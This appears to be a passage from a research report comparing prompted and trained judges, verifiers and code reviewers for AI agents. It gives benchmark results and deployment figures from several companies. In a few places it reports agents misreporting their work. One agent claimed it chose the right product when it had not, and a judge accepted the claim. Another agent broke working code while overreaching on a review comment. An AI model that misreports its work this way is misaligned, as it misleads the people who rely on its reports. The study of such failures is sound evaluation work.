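The written feedback also helped, though less. When the agent used the feedback to reconsider actions whose score had dropped, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.9%, a gain of seven tasks.

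Kim and colleagues estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much per judgment as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. Their estimate is based on the hourly price of a rented GPU and the number of judgments it can process, so a developer whose server is often idle would save less. Cost matters more for Web-Shepherd than for a judge that reads each run once, because Web-Shepherd has to score five actions at every step.

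Web-Shepherd's common errors included giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the right information, and failing to account for the effect of an earlier action. It also sometimes generated made-up checklist items, such as using a filter the website didn't have.

### Twelve prompted judges and the official rules

Most other judges of web agents read a finished run and decide whether it succeeded. To test such judges, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks and had six experts label them. Two experts labelled each run in a sample, and they agreed 89.3% of the time.

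None of the 12 prompted judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of each judge's approvals were wrong. The best, GPT-4o with the final page's accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision and recognised 83.1% of the successful runs. The benchmarks' official rules had higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. For one question, the rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a correct answer written as a full sentence.

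The prompted judges often accepted the agent's own account, much as R2E-Gym's verifier did with code. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had chosen correctly, and the judge agreed. Giving a judge more evidence didn't always help. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% with the accessibility tree added.

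The experts' labels may also be too generous. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures. By that standard, the judges' precision could be even lower.

### WebJudge: a trained model that picks the screenshots

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, ran six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had people label every run. Their automatic judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

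1. A general model lists the key requirements of the task.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only the relevant ones go on to the next step.
3. It reads the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

The second step needs one model call per screenshot, and some runs had more than 100 screenshots. The researchers therefore trained WebJudge-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to do this step by imitating several larger models. A general model such as GPT-4o or o4-mini still lists the requirements and gives the verdict, which takes only two calls per run.

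The table shows percentage agreement with people, and precision on Lù and colleagues' benchmark. The second and third columns are averages calculated from the results for each agent.

| Version | All six agents | Three agents used in training | Three other agents | Precision on AgentRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o throughout | 83.6 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| o4-mini throughout | 85.7 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
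| WebJudge-7B with a general model | 87.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 75.7 |

The trained 7B model led o4-mini by 24 of 1,800 runs. Its lead was slightly larger on agents absent from the training data, so it hadn't just learned how particular agents behave. On AgentRewardBench, o4-mini had clearly higher precision but rejected many successful runs.

This comparison shows that a small trained model can select evidence about as well as a large prompted one, at lower cost. It does not show whether a 7-billion-parameter model could give the verdict itself, so it is not a comparison between a trained judge and a prompted one.

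Prompting an open model can also work well. In *StructAgent* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B followed WebJudge's procedure without special training, and its verdicts matched people's on 129 of 150 runs, or 86%. Seven of its 21 errors were false approvals.

### Newer prompted judges

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a more elaborate prompted judge, the Universal Verifier, on GPT-5.2. It writes its criteria before seeing the run, so the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and compares them with the agent's claims. A further pass checks for actions the user didn't request, such as adding a warranty to an order.

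It also scores the agent's work separately from whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get full marks for its work but still fail the task.

The next table shows errors on 140 runs labelled by the researchers' annotators and 106 labelled by outside annotators. A small agent, Fara-7B, produced all the runs.

| Prompted judge | Failed runs approved, own labels | Good runs rejected, own labels | Failed runs approved, outside labels | Good runs rejected, outside labels |
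|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a newer model, both older judges approved fewer bad runs but rejected more good ones. The better procedure reduced false approvals further. The outside labels are the better test, because the researchers developed the verifier on the other set. Even there, judging by its F1 score and recall, only about 61% of its approvals were right, because few of the runs had succeeded.

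This judge needed no training, but an expert spent three weeks and 32 rounds of experiments building it. It contains about 2,000 lines of prompts. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 got about 70% of the way to the expert's result in a day.

### Is training still an advantage?

It is unclear whether Web-Shepherd still has its large lead over prompted models. No one seems to have tested it against a current frontier model, and most newer comparisons cover judges that read finished runs. In those comparisons, trained judges have small leads, or leads that depend on the kind of task.

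The fairest of these comparisons comes from *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), because every judge followed the same procedure. Each judge lists the information it needs, and a separate model, which stays the same throughout, inspects the live application and reports back. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with SFT and then RL, using only desktop tasks. The reward favours correct verdicts, especially those reached without an inspection, so the judge learns when it has enough evidence to decide. The table below shows the percentage of each judge's verdicts that matched the tasks' automatic checks.

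| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Prompted Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| Untrained 4B base | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained 4B judge | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 |

On the desktop tasks, training raised a small model to GPT-5.4's level. On the web tasks, training added 1.3 points, and the small model already beat both larger models before training. None of the judges did well on the web tasks, since always giving the more common verdict would score at least 50%.

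The trained judge's requests led to inspections that used about half as many tokens as those GPT-5.4 requested. For a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation, GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested a search for any slide without notes, and finding one was enough to show that the agent had failed.

Inspecting the application also reduces false approvals. In a different paper with the same name, *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier that explored the application approved 13.9% of failed desktop runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge that didn't. Part of the reduction came from counting a run as failed whenever the verifier couldn't decide, which happened in 22% of cases.

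A trained judge can be more accurate than a prompted one and still approve more failures. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes ExeVRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge recordings of computer use. It was right 84.7% of the time, against 80.3% for prompted Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for prompted GPT-5.2. Its lead came from recognising more of the successful runs (87.7%, against 74.7% and 66.5%). The published precision figures imply that ExeVRM approved about 18% of failed runs and the prompted models about 15%. ExeVRM would therefore be a poor choice for a pipeline that uses the judge to confirm purchases.

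Prompted models have improved a great deal on AgentRewardBench since 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a precision of 81.8% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and compares it with small models built to give quick decisions. One of them, Kev-4B, ranked runs about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but significantly worse than GPT-5.6 with reasoning. When its threshold was set high enough to match the larger model's precision, Kev-4B recognised only 29.3% of successful runs. Another, d1-ultra, did not differ significantly from GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

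The main reason to train a judge of finished runs is now to save money, and the savings may be modest. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that training one web agent took 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 as the judge, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per call. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-4.1, using its verdicts on 12,500 runs. A developer would soon recover the cost of such a judge by training agents repeatedly, but might not by training only one.

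## Reviewers in real use: prompted review teams, OpenAI's trained reviewer and a critic trained on user outcomes

Researchers tested almost all the reviewers described so far on tasks with known outcomes, because someone had written tests or labelled the runs. A company that reviews its own new code usually has no known outcomes to compare the reviews with. It can only look at whether an engineer changed the code after a comment, whether the team merged the change, and how much of the code they kept. Large companies collect a lot of this evidence, but it is easy to misread.

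### Cloudflare: specialist reviewers and a coordinator

Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried several existing AI code review tools but found them too inflexible for a company its size. They then tried a simple prompted reviewer, giving a language model the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) and asking it to find bugs. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model made many vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

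They replaced it with a team of agents:

1. An engineer opens a merge request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval (GitHub calls it a pull request).
2. A coordinator agent starts up to seven reviewers, each with its own prompt. They cover areas such as security, performance, documentation and compliance with the company's engineering rules, and they can search the repository.
3. The coordinator removes duplicate findings and judges how serious each one is.
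4. It posts a single comment and approves the change, or blocks it if there is a serious problem.

The system uses general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In its first 30 days it ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests, and the median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). ZenML's *AI-Orchestrated Code Review System at Scale* reports an average cost of $1.19 per review and a total of 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Engineers often revise a change and have it reviewed again, so the average merge request had 2.7 reviews and cost about $3.25. The whole month cost about $156,000.

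Engineers can force approval by writing "break glass" in a comment, and they did so on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%, according to sysdesign-wiki. The other 99.4% of verdicts were not necessarily right. If the system blocked only a small share of changes, engineers had nothing to override on the rest, and they may find it easier to satisfy a false alarm with a small edit than to dispute it. Some overrides happened because a model provider was down.

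Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) reports that the cost per review later doubled from $1.19. The engineers then cut the bill by 68% by reusing stored parts of prompts and choosing more carefully which model handled each request. A developer comparing the cost of a trained critic with that of a prompted team should therefore optimise the prompted team first.

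### Anthropic: some agents find bugs and others check them

Anthropic launched a more expensive reviewer, Code Review, in March 2026. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, a verification step then checks each suspected bug against what the code does, to remove false alarms. The system ranks the remaining findings by severity but leaves approval to a person.

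Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average cost at $15–25 per review, roughly 13 to 21 times Cloudflare's average, and the average time at about 20 minutes. O'Reilly reports that the team chose this deliberately, plotting the number of agents against the share of bugs found and picking a setting with very high recall.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. The reviewer found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings per change, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. It caught a single-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer who wrote the line said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

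*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub introduced a similar option in December 2026. This Max tier runs eight reviewers on three models and caught an estimated 67% of issues at a median cost of $7.90. The cheapest tier caught an estimated 57% for $0.19, although GitHub tested the two tiers on different sets of changes. If the estimates are roughly comparable, the Max tier costs about 40 times as much to catch 10 percentage points more issues.

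### What "less than 1% marked incorrect" leaves unmeasured

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because engineers may not mark every finding they disagree with. In an invented example, a reviewer posts 1,000 findings, and engineers fix 500, mark 8 as incorrect and ignore 492. The share marked incorrect is 0.8%, but if all the ignored findings were wrong too, the true share would be 50%.

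The figure also leaves out every bug that the reviewer missed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) found 51 changes in their own logs that Claude had passed and a second model had then reviewed. The second model reported a serious bug in 29 of them. This is one developer's record, and they may have asked for a second opinion mainly on risky changes. GitHub's benchmark is better evidence of what a second model adds. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup.

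Even a correct comment can lead to worse code. The AI company Imbue (2026) had a reviewer examine 15 tasks that an agent had already solved. The reviewer found issues in eight, mostly missing tests, and another agent tried to address them. In one case, that agent changed more than the comment required and broke working code, a failure that an evaluation based on accepted comments would have recorded as a success.

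### How the Claude Code team looks for misses

Anthropic's Claude Code team builds the company's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's layered review process. Claude runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reads the diff without having seen the author agent's work. The change then goes to bug-hunting agents, whose findings appear only if enough other agents vote for them, and to a separate security review. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

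The team also collects pull requests that it later had to revert or that caused an incident, and engineers who know the code confirm what the bug was and where. The reviewer runs on this set every day. These runs measure recall on bugs that mattered, which engineers' complaints can't do, though the set leaves out bugs nobody has noticed. The details come from a Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026).

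One pull request shows how much a single review can miss. The author agent and the reviewer went through more than 50 rounds of comments and fixes overnight. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of it had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding a few more old bugs each time. An engineer who judged each comment separately might not have marked any of them incorrect.

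Noisy reviews also create more work when the author is an agent, because the agent acts on every nitpick and each fix triggers another review. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. A reviewer that stopped reporting bugs would also improve both figures, so the team tracks recall as well.

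From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. With exactly twice as many pull requests and a 40% lower share, total reverts would have risen by 20%. The lower share is encouraging, but the reviewer isn't the only possible cause. The author agent may have improved over the same months. The team also puts new features behind switches, so it can turn off a broken feature without a revert. The team still has no mechanism that automatically tightens approval when reverts or incidents increase, and it wants one before letting more changes through without human approval.

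### OpenAI: a coding model trained to review

OpenAI trained its reviewer instead of relying on prompts alone. Trębacz and colleagues made code review a separate task in the training of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the same underlying model writes and reviews code. They explain what they wanted from the reviewer but don't describe the training data or the reward.

They put precision first, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their formula, the value of a comment depends on the probability $p$ that it is right, the cost $S$ that a correct comment saves, the cost $V$ of checking it and the further cost $F$ of a false alarm. A comment is worth posting if

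$$p\,S-V-(1-p)\,F>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15 (invented figures).

| Kind of comment | Time saved if it is right | Worth posting if the chance that it is right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 120 minutes | 19% |
| Minor bug | 30 minutes | 56% |
| Style | 5 minutes | Never |

A reviewer should therefore report a serious bug even when it is fairly unsure, and leave out style comments, including correct ones. The formula also helps explain why Anthropic could choose high recall. Having other agents check each finding first takes extra computation, but fewer false alarms reach a person and $p$ rises for the remaining comments.

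Trębacz and colleagues found that a prompted GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had repository access and could run code. Given only the diff, it still found many important problems but also made many incorrect comments. Training GPT-5-Codex for review improved the results further. When people rated reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects, its comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than GPT-5's.

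This is useful evidence that training can reduce noise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training for review. GPT-5-Codex had also received further training in coding, which probably improved its reviews. The comparison also includes only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show how the trained reviewer would have done against another company's best model with the same tools.

Trębacz and colleagues kept the deployed reviewer separate from the verifiers that supply rewards when OpenAI trains models to write code. A verifier used in training can tolerate false alarms and may receive extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer intended, often from an incomplete description. They argue that using one model for both jobs could make it bad at both.

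By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Inside the company, developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those generated entirely by Codex. The researchers take these figures as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both. But when they gave the reviewer less computation, its recall of known bugs fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so it may be somewhat worse at reviewing the work of its own underlying model.

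The 52.7% doesn't measure precision either. An author may ignore a correct comment because the bug is too minor to fix, or accept a wrong one because the suggested edit is harmless. But it has an advantage over Anthropic's "less than 1%" because it requires someone to act.

### Training a critic on what users kept

The companies above use people's reactions to judge their reviewers. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such reactions to train a reviewer. They divided records of 38,241 conversations between users and the OpenHands coding agent into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished.

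For some segments, they could tell whether the team had merged the resulting pull request. They also measured code survival, the share of a segment's lines that remained in the final merged change. An invented pull request with three segments shows how the two measures differ.

| What the user asked for | Lines written | Lines in the merged change | Merge label | Code survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
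| An export function | 100 | 20 | Success | 0.2 |
| A rewrite of most of it | 90 | 90 | Success | 1.0 |
| Log messages, which the user then deleted | 15 | 0 | Success | 0 |

The merge label gives all three segments the same credit, while code survival distinguishes the one the user kept in full. But only 4% of segments could be linked to code precisely enough to measure survival, and only 6% had a merge label.

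To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 mark 24 features of each segment. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical failures such as an outage. The researchers did not show o3 whether the code had survived. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict both the features and, where there was a label, the outcome. They added 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, which have test results.

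The features mattered much more on benchmarks than in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts with an incomplete implementation were 21 points less likely to pass the tests. In real use, segments that o3 marked as incomplete succeeded about as often as others, and segments in which the agent kept repeating a failed action had a success rate 6 points higher. Users may have stayed to repair the work in those cases, or the labels may be noisy. A request to remove or undo the work was more informative and went with a success rate 13 points lower.

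### Gains in choosing attempts and stopping early

The researchers tested the critic on real segments kept out of training and on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had each made four attempts at every issue. The last column covers only the 148 issues with both passing and failing attempts.

| Critic's training | AUC for code survival in real use | Chosen attempt passes, 148 issues |
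|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 57.9% |
| SWE-Gym only | 45% | 45.6% |
| With survival labels | 65% | 63.6% |
| With survival labels and the 24 features | 69% | 73.8% |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs was slightly worse than chance at predicting which code would survive, and its AUC for predicting merges was 48%. It had learned what makes a run pass tests in SWE-Gym, which didn't help it predict what users kept. It also chose worse than chance on SWE-bench, so the move to real users wasn't the only problem.

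With the 24 features, the gain over a random choice was 15.9 points on the 148 issues and 4.6 points over the whole benchmark, from 73.2% to 77.8%. Much of the gain may come from telling the two author models apart. When the critic chose among four attempts from the mixed pool, it gained 14.8 points, but it gained only 3.9 when all four were by Sonnet and 2.6 when all four were by Opus. A developer who uses only one author model can expect a gain closer to the single-model figures.

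The features made the critic more dependable on Opus, where the version trained without them chose 8.1 points worse than chance. But the result depended on how the researchers turned code survival into a label. The best critic was trained on labels that counted a segment as a success only if all its code survived. When the researchers trained the critic to predict the exact share of surviving code, its AUC in real use fell to 51% and its choices on SWE-bench were no better than those of the critic trained on benchmark runs.

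The critic can also reduce the number of attempts. The pipeline accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5 and makes at most eight attempts. Wang and colleagues report that this scores 17.7 points higher than a random choice and takes 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than making all eight.

The saving is plausible, but the 17.7-point gain probably isn't. In the same results, the SWE-Gym critic gained 12.9 points from early stopping, although it was worse than chance at choosing. The figures would make sense if the researchers had measured early stopping on all 500 issues but random choice on only the 148 harder ones. In that case, the best critic would have resolved 75.5% of issues, 2.4 points more than the 73.1% for a random choice.

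The study doesn't show whether a prompted frontier model would have chosen better. It compares the critic with o3 only on speed. The critic took about 1 second per segment to mark the features, and o3 took about 17. The critic also did worse in Zeng and colleagues' comparison of verifiers, where it was no better than chance on Python issues.

### Accepted comments, merged code and surviving code

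Each kind of evidence answers a different question, and a reviewer can do well on one and badly on another.

| Evidence | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The author acts on a comment | The comment seemed worth the effort | An agent may follow every nitpick, and the edit may break something |
| The team merges the change | Someone accepted the change as a whole | People may have repaired the agent's work first |
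| The code survives in the merged change | People kept this part of the agent's work | The user may have changed their mind, or nobody may have noticed a bug |
| The team later reverts the change | The change caused a problem that someone noticed | A team may switch off a faulty feature or fix it without a revert |

About 75% of the labelled test segments counted as successes when judged by whether their pull request was merged, compared with about 54% when judged by code survival. These shares are inferred from the precision of critics that approved nearly everything.

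Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better training label, because their best critic had an AUC of 69% when trained on survival and 58% when trained on merges. But each critic was tested on the kind of label it was trained on, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Without the 24 features, the difference was only one point, 65% against 64%.

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that code survival is a useful sign of good work. The researchers fine-tuned a coding agent on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full, and the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of segments chosen at random gave 46.2%, and fine-tuning on segments chosen by the critic gave 47.8%, so the critic had learned only part of what makes surviving code a useful sign.

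None of the first three signals can detect a bug that everyone missed. If an agent writes a function that rounds prices wrongly and the reviewer doesn't comment, the team may merge the code unchanged. Code survival is then 1.0, and a critic trained on it learns to approve such work. Only a later revert, incident or bug report could correct the label, which might arrive months after the developer has trained the critic.

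A company could measure a reviewer's effect more directly by turning it off for a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing later bugs and repair time with those for the reviewed changes. The same experiment could compare a trained critic with a prompted reviewer, and the bug count would include bugs that both had missed if someone found them later.

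## Do trained critics carry over to new tasks and newer models?

A critic's training data comes from particular projects and models and has one format. A pipeline can differ from that training data in four ways. Suppose a critic has learned to compare pairs of Python patches for web software, all written by one agent.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New format | The critic has to score one patch instead of choosing between two |
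| New author agent | The team replaces the coding agent with a newer model |
| New subject | The critic has to review database code |
| New use | The critic's explanation goes back to the agent as advice on repair |

A critic can cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so a team has to test for each change it expects.

### A new format

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four early trained judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, using criteria, answers and scores that GPT-4 wrote. Accounts differ on who labelled the training data for the other two, PandaLM and Auto-J. Huang and colleagues list GPT-3.5 for PandaLM and people for Auto-J, while *JudgeBench* (2024) lists crowdworkers for PandaLM and GPT-4 for Auto-J.

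The table shows accuracy on pairs, and the correlation with the reference scores for single answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Score two answers together | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Choose between two answers | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Do both pairs and single answers | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
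| Prometheus-13B | Score one answer | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at the task it was trained for, scoring single answers, but its accuracy was only 24.6% when it compared pairs of answers from JudgeLM's test set. Accuracy rose to 54.2% when the researchers had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores. A developer who needs a new format can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by keeping the format the critic was trained on and converting its output. The judges' best results are also somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 labelled both the training data and the test sets for JudgeLM and Prometheus.

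On pairs where the wrong answer looked more polished, the trained judges were right only 17–47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 was right 64–77% of the time. A classifier 20 times smaller than JudgeLM, trained on the same data, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's own test. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned general models into classifiers for a single task.

Those judges date from 2023, and the study didn't include reasoning judges such as J1 or RM-R1. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested for the same fault. They trained judges to answer yes or no about one image, then asked them to choose between two images. The scores are F1 averaged over the two possible answers, and the one-image and two-image tests come from different datasets.

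| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Match with text, two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| After SFT | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| After RL, reasoning first | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The SFT judge did best in the format it was trained on but fell to about the level of guessing in the new one, so testing only the familiar format would have led a team to pick the wrong judge. The reasoning judge's performance held up in the new format, though on matching images with text it was only 1.2 points better than the untrained base. The comparison can't separate the effect of RL from that of reasoning, and judging images is very different from reviewing agents' work. Still, it suggests that reasoning judges are less likely than the judges of 2023 to fail when the format changes.

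Judges built both to compare pairs of answers and to score single answers can also do worse when scoring single answers. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests whether judges improve other models' answers, and used it to test 10 trained judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Scoring answers one at a time usually worked worse than comparing pairs because the judges were too lenient. The most lenient gave all ten answers to a question the same high score, so the final choice was random.

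### A new author agent

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied what happens when the models being judged improve. They trained judges from three open models on pairs of answers to hard mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's judgments as examples. Some judges learned from answers by older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and others from answers by newer models, which solved 42–50%. The study defines three tests:

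- Future-proofing is the accuracy of a judge trained on older answers when it judges newer ones, minus its accuracy on older ones.
- Backward compatibility is the accuracy of a judge trained on newer answers when it judges older ones, minus the accuracy of a judge trained on older answers.
- Question generalisation is a judge's accuracy on questions absent from its training, minus its accuracy on new answers to questions it trained on.

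The table shows results for DPO-trained judges on questions that were not in their training data. As in J1's JudgeBench results, a judgment counts as correct only if it is right in both orders.

| Judge and answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, older answers | 30.8% | 33.8% | 40.8% |
| Untrained, newer answers | 27.8% | 29.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older answers, older answers | 39.4% | 56.4% | 68.6% |
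| Trained on older answers, newer answers | 33.9% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| The same judge after further training on newer answers, newer answers | 37.2% | 54.8% | 66.1% |
| Trained from scratch on newer answers, newer answers | 40.9% | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| Trained from scratch on newer answers, older answers | 39.6% | 57.2% | 66.3% |

Across all three models and three training methods, the trained judges lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points on newer answers, with an average loss of 3.6. The untrained models lost almost as much, 3.5 points on average, so most of the loss probably comes from the newer answers being harder to judge, as *Variation in Verification* also found, rather than from outdated training. Singh and colleagues conclude instead that trained judges aren't future-proof.

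Retraining from scratch on newer answers improved the judging of those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It did little harm to the judging of older answers, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A team can therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one without keeping both.

Further training the old judge takes fewer resources than retraining, but it recovered much less. It closed 3.3 points of the 7.0-point gap between the old and retrained judges for Llama, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral-24B, and none of the gap for Ministral-8B. Singh and colleagues write that further training nearly removed the advantage of retraining for Mistral-24B and Ministral-8B, but their full results don't support this.

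On multiple-choice questions that mainly test knowledge, the losses on newer answers were under 2 points, so the effect of an upgrade depends on the task. The study's newer models were ordinary chat models from 2024 and early 2025, and switching to a current coding agent is a much larger change. In Shum and colleagues' tests, SWE-Gym's verifier was no better than taking a single attempt once the agents had improved.

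A new agent may also make different kinds of mistakes. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with RL to write tests that catch faulty patches. They evaluated it on a fixed set of patches, including failed repairs by several models.

The RL-trained verifier rejected 87.4% of the incorrect patches, compared with 73.0% for a version trained only with SFT. RL also raised the precision of its approvals from 26.8% to 41.7%, and precision improved on all three outside benchmarks. That is good evidence of transfer, but more than half of the patches the RL-trained verifier approved were still wrong. The main comparisons don't include a prompted frontier model.

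### A new subject

Trained judges can do worse on new questions even when the questions are of a familiar kind. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics tests, judges scored an average of 4.9 points lower on questions absent from their training than on questions they had trained on, and one scored 10.2 points lower. The untrained models scored almost the same on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The trained judges had learned something about the particular questions in their training. A team that tests its critic on new patches for issues from its training will overestimate how well it handles new issues.

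Trained critics have had mixed results on subjects further from their training. Most of the judges in JETTS were trained mainly to assess how well chatbots follow instructions. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B at judging instruction-following, but worse at choosing between pieces of code. Most made the final code worse than the author's default answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that RewardBench understated the difference between small and large judges. Two versions of Skywork-Critic, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored only 4 points apart there, but the larger one was far more useful for choosing answers.

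*TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector of faulty agent runs that was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks and tested on agents acting in a physical or simulated environment. It recognised faulty runs almost as well as a version trained on such environments, but lost more accuracy in locating the faulty step. Detecting a failure may require less knowledge of the subject than locating it. Gains outside the training subject were also modest in earlier cases, such as CriticGPT on answers without code, Gandhi and colleagues' critic on other programming languages, and Scout on biology.

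A trained critic can help on unfamiliar tasks even when the same model without that training doesn't. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks that differed from those in their training. An agent succeeded 49% of the time when a trained verifier chose among its proposed actions. When the same verifier model was only prompted, without that training, the agent did no better than with no verifier.

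How well a critic transfers may depend on what it measures. The reward model in *PAIR* (2026) uses the agent's attention patterns, meaning which earlier parts of the text the agent draws on as it works. After training on one set of agent tasks, the reward model ranked first of 16 methods on questions that require combining several facts. A prompted judge ranked near the bottom, so prompted reviewers don't always transfer better than trained ones.

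Reasoning before scoring may also help critics carry over to new tasks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two models that predict how likely an answer in progress is to succeed. The one that reasoned first was only slightly more accurate on familiar problems, but its error was less than half the other's on harder competition mathematics. Such models guide RL training and don't review finished work, so this is indirect evidence about critics.

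### A new use

A critic that gives accurate verdicts may still give poor advice. JETTS tested this by letting an author revise an answer up to nine times in response to a judge's critiques, and then having the judge pick the final version. It compared this with two simpler procedures: keeping the author's default answer, or having the judge choose among ten separate answers.

| Judge | Choosing among ten answers | Guiding revision |
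|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge, 70B | +0.17 | 0.95 |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | +0.04 | 0.94 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Themis, 8B | −0.15 | 1.00 |

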